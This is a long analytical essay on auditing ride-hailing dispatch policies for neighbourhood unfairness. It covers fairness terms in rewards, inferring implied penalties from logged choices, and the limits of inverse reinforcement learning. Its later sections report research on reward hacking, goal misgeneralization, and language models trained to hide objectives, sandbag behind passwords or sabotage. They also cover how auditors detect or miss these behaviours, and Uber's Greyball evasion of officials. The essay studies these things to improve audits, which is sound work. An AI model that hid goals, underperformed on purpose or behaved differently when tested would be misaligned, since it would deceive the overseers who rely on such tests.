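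Raman and colleagues simulated shared rides using New York taxi records from 2016. They divided the city into ten neighborhoods by location and trained policies with four objectives: the number of requests served, total income, and income minus a penalty for unequal results between either neighborhoods or drivers. The neighborhood penalty was

λ × Var(hⱼ/kⱼ)

where hⱼ is the number of requests served in neighborhood j, kⱼ is the number made there, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

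With 50 drivers, penalizing unequal *driver* incomes gave the best results for the worst-off neighborhood and served the most riders overall. Raman and colleagues think the penalty led drivers to take shorter, cheaper trips, which left time for more of them. With 200 drivers, maximizing the number of requests served was best on both measures. Both fairness penalties lowered incomes for all drivers compared with that objective. So whether a system maximizes trips or income can matter to a neighborhood even without a fairness term. However, the fleets were tiny relative to demand, and most requests went unserved under every objective.

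Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, left the trained value function alone and changed only the score of each match. They grouped requests by both origin and destination, so their method can also help people traveling into an underserved area. Each request gets a bonus of

β × (z̄ − z)

where z is the share of past requests served in its group, z̄ is the average across groups and β sets the strength. Suppose the average is 80% but only 50% of requests from downtown to B succeed. With β = 2, each of those requests gets a bonus of 0.6, on top of the value of 1 that every request has. A group with a 95% success rate gets a penalty of 0.3. Dropping the penalties and keeping only the bonuses gave a better trade-off between fairness and the number of riders served.

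Kumar and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan for 24 hours. They tried the bonus with four dispatch methods and, for each, looked for the fairest result that kept at least 95% of the original service rate. Fairness between passenger groups improved with all four. They also combined the passenger bonus with a similar one for low-earning drivers in 175 different settings. Fifteen settings, all with weak bonuses, beat the original policy on all five measures: the share of requests served, two measures of fairness for passengers, and two for drivers. Since the researchers identified these settings after seeing the results, a company should test them on other days before relying on them.

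The researchers also compared their method with Raman and colleagues' method, which needs retraining for every change in strength. The bonus-only version was about as fair and served many more riders. It is also easier for an auditor to run, because it works with the model the company already has.

*HCRide* includes fairness in the reward. It uses data on 1.07 million orders in Shenzhen and 214,000 in New York to compare several systems with a simple method that minimizes total waiting at each moment. The table gives the results for Shenzhen.

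| System | Reduction in average wait | Reduction in unfairness between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AC-bgm: same fairness reward, different learning method | 4.03% | 6.92% |
| Lag-TRPO: same fairness reward, different learning method | 3.78% | 8.55% |
| *HCRide*, redefined to seek equal waits everywhere | 5.31% | 7.00% |
| *HCRide*, redefined to help the worst-off | 5.42% | 9.98% |
| *HCRide* | 5.48% | 13.39% |

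In New York, the full *HCRide* system reduced the average wait by 7.15% and unfairness between regions by 15.11%. It also made fewer assignments to areas drivers dislike. In Shenzhen, these made up 18.2% of orders under the simple method and about 14.7% under *HCRide*.

The first two rows matter most for finding causes because those systems had the same fairness reward as *HCRide* but closed much less of the gap. An auditor therefore can't tell from the reward alone how the trained policy will behave. None of the comparisons is *HCRide* with its fairness term switched off, which would have isolated that term's effect.

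*HCRide*'s definition of fairness also has a weakness, because it allows longer waits where there are many passengers for each driver who prefers to work in the area. If drivers avoid a Black neighborhood, the formula treats a longer wait there as fair, which builds the included-variable problem into the reward.

The drawbacks in these experiments were mostly small. Compared with the ordinary forecast under the same fairness weights, Guo and colleagues' most equal setup reduced the variation in waits by 8.4% and made the average wait 0.7% longer, or about 0.6 seconds per rider. None of these simulations shows whether drivers would put up with the changes for months.

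### Looking for evidence from live services

No company seems to have published a live test of a neighborhood fairness term in its dispatch policy. The closest field evidence concerns drivers. The randomized trial in Uber's app showed that changing what drivers see can reduce racial differences in cancellations, so experiments can isolate driver choice as a cause. NYU Stern reports that riders in high-demand areas waited less after Lyft introduced its earnings guarantee, but that doesn't show whether quieter neighborhoods benefited.

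Guo and colleagues suggest Lyft's Power Zones as a model, describing them as bonuses for drivers who accept rides in underserved areas. But KQED reported that in a later version, Personal Power Zones, Lyft paid a flat bonus at times and places where it said riders outnumbered drivers. Like surge pricing, that would do little where people have stopped asking for rides. Lauren Swiger, who drives in Oakland, called them "personal poverty zones" because she earned less than under the old percentage bonuses.

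A real test would alternate between the current policy and one with a bonus like Kumar and colleagues', and report trips, wait times and driver earnings for each neighborhood. Lyft has run experiments on this scale for other purposes.

### What a cheap fix means in law

If a fairness term closes much of the gap with little loss in performance, it could serve as the less discriminatory alternative that a claimant needs in the last step of a disparate-impact case.

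*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains the search in terms of a frontier, using US employment law as its example. A policy is on the frontier if no possible policy can perform better without leaving a larger gap, or leave a smaller gap without performing worse. If a company fills 85% of requests with a gap of ten percentage points, and another policy fills 85% with a gap of six, the company's policy isn't on the frontier. Kumar and colleagues' 15 settings are alternatives of this kind, at least in their simulator.

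Claimants rarely have the data or computing power to find such a policy themselves, and companies often protect their models as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and using a formula to estimate the frontier for the company's large one. The claimant would need only a small sample of the training data, plus estimates of the model's size and how much data the company used. But the formula covers yes-or-no decisions about individuals, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic data. It wouldn't carry over directly to dispatch, where each match changes which cars are free for the next.

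Dispatch may have a legal advantage over lending, because at least one way to correct its gaps doesn't require data on race. Coots and colleagues found that including race in the risk model would correct its errors, but fair-lending law forbids that. Kumar and colleagues' bonus depends only on how often past requests succeeded, so a company could use it without knowing who lives where. Guo and colleagues' weights use the racial makeup of each zone, so they would probably be easier to challenge legally.

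A cheap fix doesn't prove that the original policy was unlawful, and the claimant still has to show that a law covers the service. The company can also object that real drivers would log off or turn down the extra trips. A live alternating experiment would address much of that objection, but only the company can run one.

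## Inferring what the policy values from its choices

An auditor can infer the weight a policy gives a trip from the policy's choices, without retraining it. If the policy passes up a better-paid trip to neighborhood B, the extra fare it forgoes measures how much less weight it gives that trip. Explaining the figure is harder, because the same choices can come from low expected earnings in B or from a penalty that someone wrote into the reward.

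### The fare difference that changes the match

In the earlier two-area example, a trip to B had to pay $7.60 more than a trip to A before the policy would choose it. An auditor who doesn't know the formula can recover that figure from logged choices. It is best to start with batches in which one free driver could have taken either of two riders, one going to A and one to B, on trips of similar length and with similar cancellation risks. If the driver went to A when the trip to B paid $7.50 more, and to B when it paid $7.70 more, the penalty on B lies between those two figures.

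Real logs won't show such a clean switch, because the value of each place changes during the day and the auditor won't have every input. The usual solution is a logit model, which treats each choice as partly random:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − k)/σ))

P(B) is the probability that the policy chooses the trip to B, d is how much more that trip pays, k is the penalty on B, and σ is the amount of noise. When d equals k, the two trips are equally likely. With a penalty of $7.60 and σ of $2, the model gives these results:

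| Extra fare for the trip to B | Share of choices that go to B |
|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5.7% |
| $5.60 | 26.9% |
| $7.60 | 50.0% |
| $9.60 | 73.1% |
| $13.20 | 94.3% |

To estimate the penalty k, the auditor converts each share into log-odds, the logarithm of B's share divided by A's share. In this model the log-odds equal (d − k)/σ, so they form a straight line when plotted against d. The line rises from −1 at $5.60 to +1 at $9.60 and crosses zero at $7.60, which is the estimate of k. About 400 choices near that point would give a margin of error of roughly 40 cents.

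If logged trips to B never pay more than $2 extra, the policy sends nearly every driver to A, and the auditor has to guess how large the extra fare would need to be for the policy to choose B. An auditor with inside access can instead rerun a logged batch, raising the fare to B in small steps until the match changes.

The estimate of k includes the effect of anything the auditor leaves out of the comparison. If riders going to B tend to be farther from the nearest car, part of the $7.60 may be a penalty on distance, so the model needs a separate term for pickup time. If a filter discards trips to B before scoring, no fare will change the match, and k has no meaning as a price. Once the auditor has a reliable k for every area, they can compare those values with who lives in each area.

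A coverage policy involves far fewer choices, so we can usually infer only a limit on how much the company values service. In the earlier van example, a separate route to B would lose $75 a day and serve 1,500 members. If the company refuses to run it, we can infer only that it values serving each member at less than five cents a day beyond the revenue, which is weak evidence against the company. If vans already pass through B and serving it would earn $125 a day, refusing implies that the company would give up that money to avoid the area. It could also mean that someone at the company got the costs wrong.

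### Lower weight or smaller benefit

An allocation can favor a group because its members benefit more or because the policy gives them more weight. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops a method for separating these two reasons and applies it to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty program that Mexico's federal government launched in 1997. The program paid households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, and ranked them with a poverty score.

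The program's administrators had chosen at random which villages would join first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 had to wait until 2000. By comparing them, the researchers could estimate how much the money helped different kinds of households. They measured three outcomes: consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days. In their model, the value of paying household i is

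Sᵢ = wᵢ × (a + b₁Δᵢ₁ + b₂Δᵢ₂ + b₃Δᵢ₃)

Each Δ is the estimated effect of the payment on one outcome for that household, and each b is that outcome's value under the policy. The constant a is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects, and wᵢ is the implied weight on that type of household. The researchers used a logit model for whole rankings, rather than pairs, to search for the weights that made the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely.

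| Characteristic | From the ranking alone | After accounting for benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | +0.116 | +0.104 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

The figures are on a logarithmic scale, and a positive one means higher priority or weight. PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above similar non-indigenous households, but they also gained much more from the money. Their figure in the ranking was 0.606, and it would have been 1.987 if the program had given everyone equal weight. So the program gave them less priority than their larger benefits alone would have justified.

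The negative sign of the implied weight on indigenous households is less certain than the drop. The weight became positive when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only whether each household was eligible instead of its exact rank. In both cases, it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking suggested.

The full method also requires an exclusion restriction, meaning that some characteristics must affect how much a household benefits without affecting how much the policy values it. The researchers used details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Without such characteristics, weights alone could explain any ranking. Leaving out a characteristic that does matter can distort the weights on others. For example, if a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves out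 race, the bias can show up as a preference about income. The weights describe the allocation, not anyone's intentions, since officials may have been wrong about who would benefit.

In dispatch, the auditor first has to decide whose benefit to count. Björkegren and colleagues note that private companies may choose the people who bring the company the best results, as an employer does when hiring. If the auditor counts the company's earnings, a policy that serves neighborhood A because it earns more money there places no extra weight on A's residents. The result can be quite different if the auditor counts what riders gain. Suppose a car saves a rider in A 10 minutes and a rider in neighborhood B 20 minutes, because B has few buses. If the policy treats the two requests as equally valuable, it counts each minute saved in B half as much as a minute saved in A.

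Estimating those gains would be difficult. PROGRESA paid nearly every household in the sample the same amount, so the researchers could treat the costs as equal. Sending a car to B, however, can cost more than sending one to A and can leave someone else waiting. A company could measure the gains by randomly varying service. For the exclusion restriction, the auditor might use canceled buses. Cancellations make a ride more valuable, but there is no reason for them to be an input to the dispatch policy if the comparison holds fares and demand constant.

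### Many rewards can explain the same choices

The logit estimate puts a price on a single choice, but a learned policy also considers what happens afterward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of behavior over many steps and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field. Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that their standard model and a common version of inverse reinforcement learning are the same. In both, the probability of an action a in state s is

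P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)/λ)

Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. The sum in the denominator covers all available actions, and λ plays the same role as σ above. The choices show how the Qs of different actions compare, but not how much of each Q is immediate reward and how much is future value.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. With 500 states and ten actions in each, the reward consists of 5,000 numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so even a perfect record of the policy supplies only 4,500 independent numbers. That leaves 500 free, one for each state. The auditor could therefore assign B any value and still find a reward that fits every choice.

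One way to construct such rewards is called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, analyzed as a way to help software learn faster. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. To compute this term, one assigns each state a number, called its potential, and subtracts the current state's potential from the discounted potential of the next state. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, adding such a term is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

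In the two-area example, let the potential of B be −$8 and that of everywhere else be zero. Since γᵈ is 0.95, a driver who arrives in B now pays a charge of $7.60 and gets $8 back on leaving. (The formula also credits 40 cents for staying in B for as long as a trip takes.)

| | Reward based on fares only | Reward with the charge and refund |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being in A | $20 | $20 |
| Value of being in B | $12 | $20 |
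| Score of the trip to A | 12 + 19 = 31.0 | 12 + 19 = 31.0 |
| Score of the trip to B | 14 + 11.4 = 25.4 | 14 − 7.6 + 19 = 25.4 |

The value of B rises to $20 because a driver there can expect the $8 refund. Trips out of B also keep the same scores, since the refund offsets the increase in the value given up. Only one of the two reward formulas explicitly penalizes B, but both policies would make the same matches.

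A low starting estimate for B can have the same effect as the charge and refund. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with matching value estimates. So an auditor can't tell from behavior alone whether engineers added the charge and refund or started the policy with a low estimate.

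The choices also contain no information about cases that never arise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment, an observer can identify the reward only up to shaping and up to changes to the reward in situations the policy never reaches. If cars never go to part of B, an auditor can't infer how the reward treats it.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action, called an anchor, in every state. Kang proves that this identifies all the other rewards if the analyst also knows the discount factor and how actions lead from one state to another. Idling could be the anchor in dispatch, because Lyft's published reward for idle time is zero. That would rule out the charge and refund above, which together give a small reward for idling in B. The auditor would still have to check in the code that idling earns zero in every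 state.

### Raising demand in B

An explicit penalty in a real system would probably come without a refund. An engineer might, for example, deduct a few dollars from the score of every trip to a particular area. An auditor with a simulator can separate such a charge from low expected earnings by changing the earnings:

1. Estimate the penalty on B under the current policy.
2. Retrain the policy with demand unchanged, making sure that it gets plenty of experience in B, and estimate the penalty again.
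3. Add ride requests in B until drivers who arrive there go on to earn as much as those who arrive in A.
4. Retrain the policy and estimate the penalty once more.

Suppose the penalty starts at $7.60. Drivers may actually earn only $12 after arriving in B. They may earn $17, but the policy underestimates this as $12. Or they may earn $17 and the policy estimates this correctly, but the reward includes a charge of $4.75 for every arrival in B. The table shows the expected test result in each case, assuming that the value of A stays at $20 and the charge doesn't affect the other values.

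| Penalty on trips to B | B is worth $12 | B is worth $17 but underrated | B is worth $17, with a $4.75 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | $7.60 | $7.60 | $7.60 |
| Retrained, same demand | $7.60 | $2.85 | $7.60 |
| Retrained, B now worth $20 | $0 | $0 | $4.75 |

A penalty based on expected earnings disappears when earnings become equal, but an explicit penalty remains. Retraining with the same demand also helps because it reveals mistaken estimates.

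The test wouldn't detect the charge with the $8 refund, because that penalty also disappears when earnings are equal. This is the right result, because the policy would treat B exactly as a fares-only policy would at any level of demand. That follows from Ng and colleagues' proof, which covers every environment with the same discount factor.

A penalty that disappears in the simulator still affects riders today. If the low earnings reflect censored demand, the policy partly caused them. The result is also only as reliable as the simulator. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a deployed dispatch policy.

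### What several environments can reveal

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of the idea behind this test. An observer can identify a reward up to a constant by seeing choices made under it in two environments that differ enough. The environments can differ in how actions lead to new states or in the discount factor. Changing the discount factor alters the weight on future value but not the immediate reward, which helps separate the two within a score.

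In the simplest case, the discount is zero and the policy ignores everything after the current trip. If the reward includes only fares, the policy takes the $14 trip to B over the $12 trip to A. If the reward also includes the charge and refund, the policy subtracts $7.60 from the trip to B, ignores the later refund and goes to A. So changing the discount can distinguish two rewards that no change in demand would distinguish.

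In practice, the environments must differ substantially because the auditor's estimates contain errors. Suppose B is worth $8 less than A at any discount and there is no explicit charge. The penalty on B is $7.60 when the trip discount, γᵈ, is 0.95 and $7.52 when it is 0.94. If the auditor measures the first penalty as $7.65, solving the two equations gives a value difference of $13 and an explicit bonus of $4.70 for trips to B. With discounts of 0.95 and 0.50, the same five-cent error would produce a bonus of only six cents.

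The same ambiguity makes it risky to predict how a policy would behave elsewhere. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied three standard models of how rewards lead to behavior. Under two of them, both with some randomness in the choices, a reward inferred from perfect data ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. But under all three, the inferred reward may fail with a different discount or in an environment where actions have different consequences, even if the change is tiny.

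In a city where 10% of riders cancel, a reward of $10 for each completed trip and nothing for a cancellation averages $9 per match. A reward of $9 for every match, cancelled or not, has the same average and so leads to the same choices. In a city where half of riders cancel, the first reward averages $5 and the second still averages $9. An auditor who had observed only the city with 10% cancellations couldn't know which reward the policy was using.

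Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid maps that share a reward. A reward learned on the first map works on both, but one learned on the second can fail on the first because the second map leaves the reward ambiguous.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which to observe an expert. It first observes the expert in every available environment, then repeatedly picks the one that should add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's tests, this produced an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. An auditor could use the same approach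 to decide whether the next retraining run should add riders in B, add drivers or speed up the roads. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it could find a penalty for arriving in B only if the auditor had listed "arrives in B" as a feature.

### When the assumed decision model is wrong

All these inferences depend on an assumption about how the policy turns a reward into choices. Suppose the auditor knows that B is worth $8 less than A but assumes a trip discount of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.95. Expected earnings then seem to explain only $7.20 of the $7.60 penalty, and the auditor reports an explicit charge of 40 cents that doesn't exist. An auditor who assumes that the policy considers only the current trip would report the entire $7.60 as an explicit charge. Cao and colleagues note that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly make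 this second assumption.

Skalse and Abate proved that errors in the assumed discount can distort the inferred reward much more than this. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Even if the assumed discount is only very slightly wrong, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The same is true of errors about where actions lead. These are worst cases, and the typical error may be much smaller. They cite an experiment by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that wrong models can cause large errors but better models reduce them.

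A wrong assumption about noise is less serious. If the auditor assumes too much or too little randomness, all the inferred rewards grow or shrink by the same factor. The penalty in dollars doesn't change, because it is the ratio of B's effect to the effect of a dollar in fares.

The auditor can't solve the problem by inferring the decision model from the same choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a reward and a decision model from behavior alone. Choices that avoid B could come from a reward for earnings and an accurate calculation, or from a reward for serving B and a consistently wrong calculation.

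Dispatch software is easier to analyze than the human behavior that many of these methods were designed to explain, because an inside auditor can read the discount factor, the filters and the matching method in the code. An outside auditor has to assume them and should report a range of results. In the example, if any trip discount from 0.90 to 0.95 is plausible, the estimated explicit charge on B ranges from zero to 40 cents.

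## What the audits imply for checking a learned policy's objective

An auditor can establish that a learned dispatch policy causes long waits in neighborhood B without knowing what objective it is optimizing. Its reward may leave out something people care about, or its estimates may be wrong. It may have learned a goal that matched the reward only during training, or it may behave differently when someone tests it. These four problems can produce the same waits, but they need different repairs.

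| Diagnosis | What happens in B | Evidence that supports it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward | Drivers really do earn less there, and the reward ignores riders who get no car | The estimates are accurate, and the gap shrinks when the reward changes | Change the reward |
| False estimates | Drivers could earn more there than the value function predicts | Actual earnings exceed the estimates, and correcting them shrinks the gap | Collect better data |
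| Different goal | Trips downtown always paid best in training, so the policy learned to send cars downtown | Cars still go downtown when B pays better and the estimates are correct | Train under more varied conditions |
| Test-dependent behavior | Test riders get good service and ordinary riders don't | The logs show different service for test requests and similar ordinary ones | Remove whatever identifies the tests |

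AI safety researchers have studied the first of these as part of reward hacking, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as doing well on a substitute reward and badly on the true one. The paper cites a definition under which a substitute is "hackable" if it ever ranks the worse of two policies higher. Suppose one dispatch policy earns drivers $30.00 an hour and fills 60% of requests in B, while another earns them $29.80 and fills 85%. A reward that counts only earnings ranks the first policy higher. That reward is hackable for anyone who thinks the extra rides are worth 20 cents an hour per driver, even though the policy exploits no bug and does what the company trained it to do.

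False estimates and a different goal are harder to tell apart. With a formula like Lyft's, an auditor can correct the estimated value of B and see whether the penalty on trips there shrinks. If it doesn't and the code contains no explicit charge, something other than expected earnings is driving the choice. DiDi's GenMatch uses a single trained model for most of the pipeline and may have no separate estimate to correct, so an auditor might be unable to tell whether the cause is a false estimate or a different goal.

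When a learned policy causes service redlining, the most likely explanations are an incomplete reward or false estimates. The published rewards count earnings or fares and leave out most of what happens to a rider who gets no car. Censored demand and sparse data can both make the estimates too low. A different goal is less likely in a system like Lyft's, because the matching software calculates each score from earnings and values, and the values keep changing with current trips. I base this judgment on published designs, because no public case of service redlining has been traced to a learned policy. Amazon's exclusion of two Washington ZIP codes fits none of the four diagnoses, because people made that decision.

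### What measured outcomes can establish

Whether a dispatch policy uses data on a group doesn't show whether it harms that group. A policy can do harm without such data, and Guo and colleagues' fairness weights, which used the racial makeup of each zone, made waits more equal.

A good score on the reward is no evidence of how well a policy serves riders whom the reward leaves out. It is evidence against large errors in the policy's estimates across the whole city, because those would lower earnings, but it is little evidence against errors in a small area. If B accounts for 2% of drivers' earnings and false estimates lose a tenth of that, total earnings fall by only 0.2%, and the gains from one of DiDi's upgrades could easily hide that loss.

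An audit of outcomes measures a policy's effects, but many different rewards can explain the same behavior. The effects can still rule out some goals, as when the marginal reward test shows that a policy isn't maximizing earnings. To distinguish among the remaining goals, the auditor has to test the policy under changed conditions where those goals lead to different choices.

### A goal that matched the reward only in training

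The standard demonstration of this problem used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, where the player starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earned points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

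Goal misgeneralization means that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define it with two probabilities. For the path τ that an agent takes in the new environment, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The probability of the path under policies that aren't optimizing anything is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

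p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

This excludes an agent that simply gets stuck, because its path looks no more like the pursuit of a goal than like aimless behavior.

Another of their games is closer to dispatch. The agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to take every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A dispatch policy could learn to value being downtown for its own sake if being downtown had always led to high earnings.

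Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. A dispatch company could vary its training in a similar way by including simulated days when B is the best-paid part of the city.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history shapes its goals. They trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Some learned one target, and others learned a second one afterward. The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing each of 276 pairs in 100 mazes.

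They gave each object a score and fitted a logit model, the same kind of model an auditor can use to estimate how a policy values trips to B. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the new target didn't have. If the same happens in dispatch, a policy trained in one city and then adapted to another could retain preferences that made sense only in the first. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a maze with two objects is far simpler than a city.

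An auditor also can't assume which feature an agent will rely on. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

The same ambiguity affects attempts to train honest AI systems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will say instead of learning to be honest. This can happen even if every evaluation in training was correct, because the agent then gets the same reward for predicting the evaluator as for being honest.

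### Audits of language models with a planted objective

Researchers test whether auditors can detect a hidden goal by planting one in a language model and asking people who don't know the goal to look for it. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with a model trained to hide a reward-hacking objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

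Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. The AI company Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which make a model's internal activity readable. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents.

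*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that included innocent models. Auditors received five models, some of which hid their abilities by underperforming on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The innocent models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. For the first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly and flagged all three innocent ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every model that had hidden its abilities, but it sometimes improved innocent models too.

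Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses in each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
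|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

Access to a model's internals helped only when the agent could use what it found. The "honesty" tool often made models report problems they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The best tool didn't use the model's internals at all. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, with an average success rate of 51.3% for the easiest type and 22.2% for the hardest.

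People can still find evidence that auditing agents miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a human auditor working with an AI agent had to pick out three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from a group of five. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. The agent had collected clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured it. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behavior. A citywide average can hide a badly served neighborhood in the same way. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behavior, so the result doesn't show that the audit would catch one that was.

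### The newest tests

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about protected attributes in medical models, training them to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treat young patients more aggressively or choose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten answers that displayed the bias and then investigated further. Across 163 models, it identified the racial bias most successfully, followed by the gender bias and then the age bias. It did better with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. A dispatch policy produces no written reasoning, and a real auditor wouldn't start with ten examples of the problem.

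In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues trained models on examples of a suspected behavior while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already had the behavior in some hidden situation should learn it faster than one that didn't. This method separated seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were built on. It also worked on an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, a behavior nobody had planted. With 5% of the parameters trainable, that model reached 64% of the level it reached with full training on that behavior, and 0% on two unrelated behaviors.

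The auditor has to suspect the behavior already, because someone has to write the examples, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues also chose *AuditBench* models that clearly displayed their behavior. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

False alarms remain a serious problem. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditor on an ordinary model with no planted goal, using a prompt that forbade the model to deny having one. In only 8% of attempts did the auditor conclude that there was no hidden goal. It usually reported that the model was trying to maximize user engagement. With two other prompts, it reached the correct conclusion in about half of the attempts.

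### Planting problems in a dispatch policy

Dispatch auditors could test their own methods this way. A company could make 20 copies of its policy in a simulator and add a hidden charge for arrivals in B to ten of them. An outside team would then try to identify the altered copies. Varying the charge from 50 cents to $5 would show the smallest penalty the audit can detect, and the unchanged copies would show how often it raises a false alarm. In similar simulated tests for spatial gaps, the six-step protocol missed most unfair systems.

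The language-model games also support giving auditors more access than a customer has. Searching the data helped in Anthropic's game, and permission to train the models helped Taylor and colleagues' auditors. The equivalents in dispatch would be access to the trip records behind the value function and the ability to retrain the policy. But some internal tools produced poor results, which suggests that auditors should also get enough time and practice to use their access.

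The success rates don't carry over. Lyft's reward is a dollar amount, and an inside auditor can read the code that calculates it. A language model usually goes through several kinds of training, and no single formula describes the goal it ends up with. An auditor can also calculate waits in every district for a whole year, but can try only a tiny fraction of the conversations people might have with a language model. Finding that a dispatch policy underserves B should therefore be much easier than finding a rare hidden behavior in a chatbot.

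A planted problem may also be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small part of a model, which may leave clearer traces than a behavior that develops gradually. A planted charge on B has a similar weakness, because it would test whether auditors can find an explicit penalty but not whether they can recognize years of censored demand.

### Systems that respond to the auditor

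A company can make a test useless by identifying the testers and treating them differently, as Uber did in Portland, Oregon. Uber began operating there without a permit in December 2014. On December 5, a city official at a concert hall booked four Uber rides within half an hour, and all four drivers canceled. Uber was using a program called Greyball to identify officials and show them "ghost cars" in a fake version of its app, according to the City of Portland's *Audit recommendations resonate in wake of Uber news*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times.

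The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber tagged 17 accounts in the city, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber acknowledged using the software to avoid officials but said it had created the program to prevent fraud and protect drivers.

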